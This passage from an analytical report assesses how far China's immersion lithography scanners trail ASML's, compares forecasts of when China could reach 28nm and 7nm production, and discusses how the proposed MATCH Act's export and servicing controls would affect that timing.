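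The count of ten million wafers is plausible. It presumably includes every pass through the scanner, since a chip has many layers. At 100 wafers an hour and 92% availability, one scanner completes about 800,000 passes a year, so ten million would take about twelve machines one year, or four machines three years. The 92% availability, equivalent to about 29 days of downtime a year, is respectable but not outstanding. Graphien puts ASML's immersion scanners above 97%, or under 11 days of downtime.

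The 90% figure is harder to interpret because SMEE did not explain whether it counts parts or their value, and the remaining 10% could include some of the most difficult parts. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) also attributed the figure to the company. The figure applies to dry KrF and i-line machines, so it cannot be assumed to hold for an immersion scanner, which needs a 193nm laser and a much larger lens.

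The newspaper's account of the exhibition does not mention immersion, the SSA/800-10W or an ArF scanner on sale, although SMEE had claimed in May 2025 that its 90nm ArF system was in mass production. SMEE described itself as the only Chinese company able to deliver front-end dry scanners in stable volume. The word "dry" would fit a split in which SMEE kept the dry machines while Yuliangsheng and Aishengna took over immersion, but SMEE may equally have kept quiet about an immersion project of its own.

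### Reasons to exaggerate

Some analysts distrust Chinese announcements of this kind on principle. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an essay by Wentz and Lin for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, concerns an electron-beam machine that the city of Hangzhou had promoted. The machine draws lines as fine as 8nm, but it writes them point by point and is much too slow for mass production. Wentz and Lin argue that such publicity brings local governments, universities and companies recognition and funding from Beijing. Announcements also often coincide with tension with the United States.

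The argument fits Zhangjiang Group's 2023 WeChat post, since removed. It is a good reason to ask for evidence, but a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, because a company with a working scanner would want recognition and funding just as much. Wentz and Lin consider the Hangzhou machine a real advance for Chinese research, despite the hype. Export controls also give Chinese toolmakers a motive to conceal progress.

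The two clearest errors about SMEE-type scanners also don't fit the argument well, because the exaggeration began after officials had published their figures. MIIT published a resolution of 65nm, and journalists and readers described the machine as 8nm. The Ministry of Science and Technology bought a 110nm scanner, and others reported it as 28nm.

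## How far behind ASML are China's immersion scanners?

The best-documented Chinese immersion scanner resembles a machine that ASML launched in 2008, about 17 years before SMIC began testing the Chinese one. The performance gap is harder to measure because nobody has published reliable figures for a Chinese immersion scanner. China's planned output for 2026 is under 4% of ASML's. Forecasts of mass production range from 2028 to 2038, partly because the forecasters have different machines in mind.

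These comparisons concern the scanners of Yuliangsheng and Aishengna. They apply to the SSA/800-10W only if its design went into one of those machines.

### Design, performance and volume

PhoneArena's *SMIC is testing the first Chinese-built immersion lithograhy machine*, an account of the Financial Times report, likens Yuliangsheng's scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i, which could make 32nm chips with single exposures. All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year* reports that Chinese media made the same comparison in 2026, but they may have repeated the earlier one.

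The comparison is weak evidence of quality. ASML's immersion lenses already have an NA of 1.35, close to the limit that water allows, so ASML has since concentrated on improving overlay and speed. A Chinese scanner could share the general design of the NXT:1950i and still be less accurate and much slower.

ASML's most advanced immersion scanners expose well over 300 wafers an hour, and the NXT:1980Di achieves an overlay of 2.5nm between machines. Raaijmakers notes that Chinese sources almost never report throughput, and guesses that a working Chinese scanner exposes "only a handful of wafers per hour", perhaps a twentieth of the commercial minimum of about 100 wafers per hour. Raaijmakers bases this guess on the difficulty of scanning fast without creating bubbles or droplets or losing accuracy, and on SMEE's earlier trouble with dry scanners, not on a measurement.

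JPMorgan's analysts cautioned in July that building a few machines does not show that factories could use them for mass production, which demands accuracy, speed, good yields and consistent results over thousands of wafers. The Straits Times reported that the anonymous source who identified Aishengna to Reuters also thought the company's machine was far from matching ASML's.

A slower scanner has to be cheaper to compete. Hutcheson, in *The Chip Insider®*, a TechInsights newsletter, estimated that SMEE's SSA800 would need to sell for a small fraction of the price of ASML's immersion scanners. Those cost about $90 million each. If one exposes 300 wafers an hour, a machine that exposes 100 would have to cost about $30 million to offer the same capacity for the money, and one that exposes five would have to cost $1.5 million. The price would have to be lower still to make up for the extra factory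 space and any spoiled wafers. But Chinese chipmakers that cannot buy from ASML would accept much worse value for money.

Volume is easier to compare, although the Chinese figures are plans. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and intends to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Aishengna's reported five machines would be just under 4% of ASML's output in 2026, and its planned 20 would be about 12% in 2027. Twenty machines would put Aishengna ahead of Nikon, the only other maker of immersion scanners, which sold 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next.

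The number of scanners overstates China's capacity if the machines are slow. Five scanners processing 100 wafers an hour each would match the output of fewer than two of ASML's fastest machines. At five wafers an hour each, their combined output would be a twelfth of that of one such ASML machine.

### The forecast for the mid-2030s

The forecasting group AI Futures Project and The Substrate published the most detailed public forecast, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, in June 2026. They used two methods, both based on the history of ASML and its customers, to estimate when domestic immersion scanners capable of making 7nm chips would enter large-scale commercial use in China.

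One method starts from the date when China began and adds the time the world's chip industry needed. The other matches China's best current machine to a point in ASML's history and adds the time ASML needed from there. Each method has an early and a late version.

| Method | Starting point in China | Precedent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry history, early | 2002, SMEE founded | 30 years, from Nikon's first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7nm production (2018) | 2032 |
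| Industry history, late | 2011, SMEE's first KrF scanner | 27 years, from ASML's first KrF scanner (1991) to TSMC's 7nm production (2018) | 2038 |
| Product matching, early | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 2033 |
| Product matching, late | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 11 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7nm production (2018) | 2036 |

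The results centre on about 2035. AI Futures Project presents them as a starting point, to be adjusted for differences between China's situation and ASML's.

A month later, The Information reported that production had begun in Shanghai. This does not contradict the forecast, which concerns machines that can make 7nm chips and that factories use on a large scale. Five scanners for testing, with no published results, meet neither condition. Some readers nevertheless thought the forecast had already failed, and *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article by ChinaTechNews staff, contrasted the first deliveries planned for 2026 with a forecast "barely a month old". AI Futures Project also knew that Yuliangsheng aimed to begin mass production in 2027, and expected its machine to resemble the NXT:1950i. Such a machine could make 28nm chips, and perhaps finer ones with serious yield problems,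 but would still be some way from high-volume 7nm production.

The misunderstanding comes partly from the forecast's introduction, which gives the mid-2030s for "immersion deep ultraviolet" machines without mentioning 7nm. The forecast gives no date for 28nm chips, which the SSA/800-10W is meant to make.

### Is ASML the right precedent?

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because three of the four calculations end with the same event, TSMC's 7nm production in 2018. TSMC could not have made 7nm chips in 2010 even with a perfect immersion scanner, because the rest of the process did not exist. ASML's history therefore includes years in which the scanner was not the only thing holding the industry back. SMIC already makes 7nm chips on ASML's machines, so the rest of the process already exists for a Chinese scanner that is good enough. This is a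 good reason to expect China to need less time than ASML did.

The early industry estimate has the opposite flaw. Nikon had a research machine to deliver in 1988, while SMEE was a new company in 2002 and had none. AI Futures Project concedes that SMEE started further back than ASML, which grew out of existing work at Philips, so on that comparison 2032 is optimistic for China.

Product matching depends heavily on which ASML machine the Chinese prototype resembles. AI Futures Project chose ASML's systems of 2007. If the prototype already matched the NXT:1950i as launched in 2008, both results would be a year earlier, 2032 and 2035. If it was closer to ASML's first immersion scanner, shipped in 2004, they would be 2036 and 2039. Without performance figures for Yuliangsheng's machine, outsiders cannot tell which match is best.

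A bigger weakness is that AI Futures Project considered only ASML, leaving out Nikon because ASML has 98.7% of the immersion market. Nikon's 11 machines in a year would be closer to 8% of unit sales at ASML's present volume, so the 98.7% may be a share of revenue or cover a different period. Either way, Nikon's small share is no reason to ignore it, because a Chinese company would also be entering a market that ASML dominates, and only Nikon has long experience of selling immersion scanners in that position.

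Nikon's experience suggests that making a good scanner isn't enough to win customers. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography who is probably the same person as Graphien, rejects estimates that China will make the restricted immersion scanners by 2030. The engineer argues that Nikon's scanners are as good as ASML's, yet even Nikon cannot get them into advanced factories. But Nikon's customers were free to buy from ASML, whereas the Chinese government can push its chipmakers towards domestic machines, and export controls can leave them no other choice. Nikon's experience is therefore a strong warning about selling a Chinese scanner abroad, but a weaker one about its use in China.

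The forecast's account of SMEE may also be out of date. It says that SMEE has had sustained sales only of i-line machines. SMEE sold about $50 million worth of a KrF scanner in the early 2010s before discontinuing it for lack of interest, and has made no commercial sales of the SSA600 since building a prototype in 2011. By November 2026, however, SMEE was claiming that its KrF scanners were in volume production and running at leading factories. If that is true, SMEE has overcome a failure that the forecasters counted against it, though KrF scanners are dry machines, not immersion ones.

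They wrote that the SSA800 "appears to exist mostly in statements and industry rumors". They said SMEE might have some 28nm prototypes, but judged that the company was years from a viable commercial machine and thought Yuliangsheng was moving faster.

### The case for faster progress

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expect China to reach high-volume production of immersion scanners within two to five years, between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), published in September. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030.

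UBS and AI Futures Project disagree less than their dates suggest. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* says UBS analysts studied Chinese patents on light sources and lasers and found them about as mature as ASML's technology was in 2004. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner that year and the NXT:1950i five years later. At a similar pace, China would have a solid 28nm-class machine in about 2031, at the late end of the UBS range. ASML didn't ship the NXT:1980Di until 2015, so the same history supports a much later date for 7nm. However, the UBS comparison was mainly about EUV, and patents are better evidence of what engineers are working on than of what a factory can use.

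China has several reasons to expect to beat ASML's pace. The most important is that its engineers know which approaches worked, partly from ASML's patents. They can also take apart the ASML machines China already owns. In the separate EUV project, around 100 recent graduates reverse-engineer components, and people involved told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML employees. The same approach should work better for immersion scanners because they are older and better understood.

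People can transfer knowledge that patents leave out. AI Futures Project, for example, credits SMIC's rise to its chief executive, Liang Mong Song, and engineers who came with Liang after careers at TSMC and Samsung. Chinese hackers have also broken into ASML several times, and a former employee took trade secrets to China, although ASML said the theft was unlikely to be material to its business.

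Money is less of a constraint for China's suppliers than it was for ASML. The third phase of China's state chip fund has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its targets. Suppliers can develop a lens or a laser without first proving that it will be profitable. Their home market is also growing. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment to rise from about $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028. Chipmakers must already buy half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, and the memory-chip maker YMTC is moving towards factories equipped mostly with Chinese machines.

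SMEE's packaging business shows that Chinese lithography machines can win customers. Packaging machines print coarse patterns, often to connect finished chips. AMIES, the company SMEE spun off to sell them, claimed to have 500 machines installed by the end of 2025, and Raaijmakers's industry sources consider its machines at least as reliable as those of the American market leader, Veeco. Packaging machines are much simpler than immersion scanners, but AMIES has had to learn how to build machines in quantity and keep them running for customers.

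Shortages can also help ASML's competitors win customers. During the Covid pandemic, ASML could not make enough i-line scanners, and Canon won large orders from TSMC. Export controls have created a longer-lasting shortage in China, so a scanner that no chipmaker in Taiwan would choose could get years of use and improvement there.

AI may also help with software and simulation, but AI Futures Project is unsure how much, because engineers still have to test physical parts and materials.

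### Foreign parts, photoresist and reluctant buyers

China had several of these advantages before and still missed its targets. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 called for domestic production of immersion scanners before 2025. SMIC only began testing Yuliangsheng's scanner in 2025, and the machine contained foreign parts.

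The laser and the lens are among the hardest parts to replace, and Tom's Hardware says China is thought to lack good substitutes for lasers and precision optics. Three foreign-owned suppliers, Cymer (owned by ASML), Gigaphoton and Coherent, have more than 80% of the market for ArF lasers. The main Chinese candidate, Beijing RSLaser, has a prototype intended for 90nm and 65nm-class machines, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML's lenses come from the German company Zeiss, whose relevant subsidiary works exclusively with ASML on EUV optics. Outsiders do not know whether Aishengna's machines contain any Japanese equipment.

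A factory also needs other machines and materials to use the scanner. One of these machines, the coater track, spreads resist on each wafer, bakes it and develops the pattern after exposure. Tokyo Electron of Japan had 89% of the track market in 2022. The Chinese maker Kingsemi has reached 28nm-class capability, so tracks are a smaller problem for the SSA/800-10W's intended use than for 7nm chips.

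Photoresist is a greater weakness. Four Japanese companies supply 72.5% of ArF resist, and Chinese companies make less than 1% of the immersion type. Nata Opto-electronic, a Chinese supplier, qualified an ArF resist with a customer in 2020 but has sold little since. Xuzhou B&C, another Chinese supplier, has immersion resists for 45nm to 28nm processes, but its chairman expects mass production of China's most important advanced resists to take another five years.

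Reliance on foreign parts and photoresist makes the fully domestic machine that Patel forecasts by 2030 hard to achieve. It is less of an obstacle to the high-volume production UBS expects, because Chinese factories already use Japanese resist with their ASML scanners and can use it with domestic ones as long as Japan permits the sales. A scanner with a Japanese lens could also work well, but China would still be vulnerable to new export controls.

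Chipmakers' reluctance to use domestic scanners would slow both. In 2023, a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared" to run one in its factories. The caution makes commercial sense, because a poor scanner can spoil wafers that have already been through hundreds of other steps. But toolmakers find many faults only when a factory runs their machines on real wafers, so the refusal also leaves those faults unfixed. SMIC's trial suggests this is starting to change, but the trial's scale is unknown, and SMIC may be using the scanner only on undemanding layers.

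A usable 28nm-class scanner seems plausible around 2030, though some of its parts may be foreign. Large-scale 7nm production on Chinese scanners by then would require much faster progress than ASML made, so it is more reasonable to expect it in the early to mid-2030s. One credible set of throughput and overlay figures could quickly change both estimates.

### What the timing means for export controls

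Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i scanners, and newer immersion models already required one. Many Chinese companies can still buy the older machines. TrendForce relayed a report that ASML sold about 70% of its immersion scanners to Chinese customers in 2024.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would close this route. It would ban exports of immersion scanners to every buyer in China and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which the US could extend its own rules to their companies, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* explains. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that the bill's sponsors had dropped some other restrictions but kept the countrywide ban on immersion scanners. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed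 the bill by 36 votes to 8 in April 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it.

By early December, the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. Negotiators had also softened the servicing rules. Earlier versions would have banned ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China, whereas the new one would require it to get American permission. Congress expects to vote before its year-end recess, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. The Dutch government calls the bill an unacceptable extension of American jurisdiction, and JPMorgan estimates that it could reduce ASML's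 2028 revenue by 10%.

If UBS is right, a sales ban could become much less effective for 28nm chips between 2028 and 2031. For 7nm chips, including China's AI processors, it could remain effective into the 2030s. But the ban would itself bring those dates forward. Chinese chipmakers prefer ASML's machines when they can get them, so ending the sales would give Aishengna the customers and test wafers it needs.

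Servicing is the more immediate problem, because ASML's engineers keep most of China's roughly 343 immersion scanners running. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* cites experts who think the machines could all stop working within a year without that help. Aishengna could not replace them. Even if it met its 2026 and 2027 targets, its 25 scanners would equal 7% of the fleet in number and probably much less in output.

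Analysts disagree about whether a ban on servicing ASML's machines in China would slow the country's development of its own scanners. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) argues that continued servicing speeds that development. A factory whose ASML machines run well can spare more wafers and engineers to test a domestic one. @lithos_graphein fears that a ban would speed development instead, because once ASML withdraws, Chinese engineers could study the abandoned machines part by part and collect operating data that ASML now keeps even from the factories.

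The second argument is partly persuasive, but China can already dismantle an ASML scanner if it is willing to lose that machine's output. China would gain more from the operating data, and useful data come from machines that still work. A complete servicing ban would therefore probably hurt Chinese chip production quickly and help Chinese toolmakers more slowly. Under the softened bill, both effects would be less certain because they would depend on how often American officials allow ASML to do repairs.
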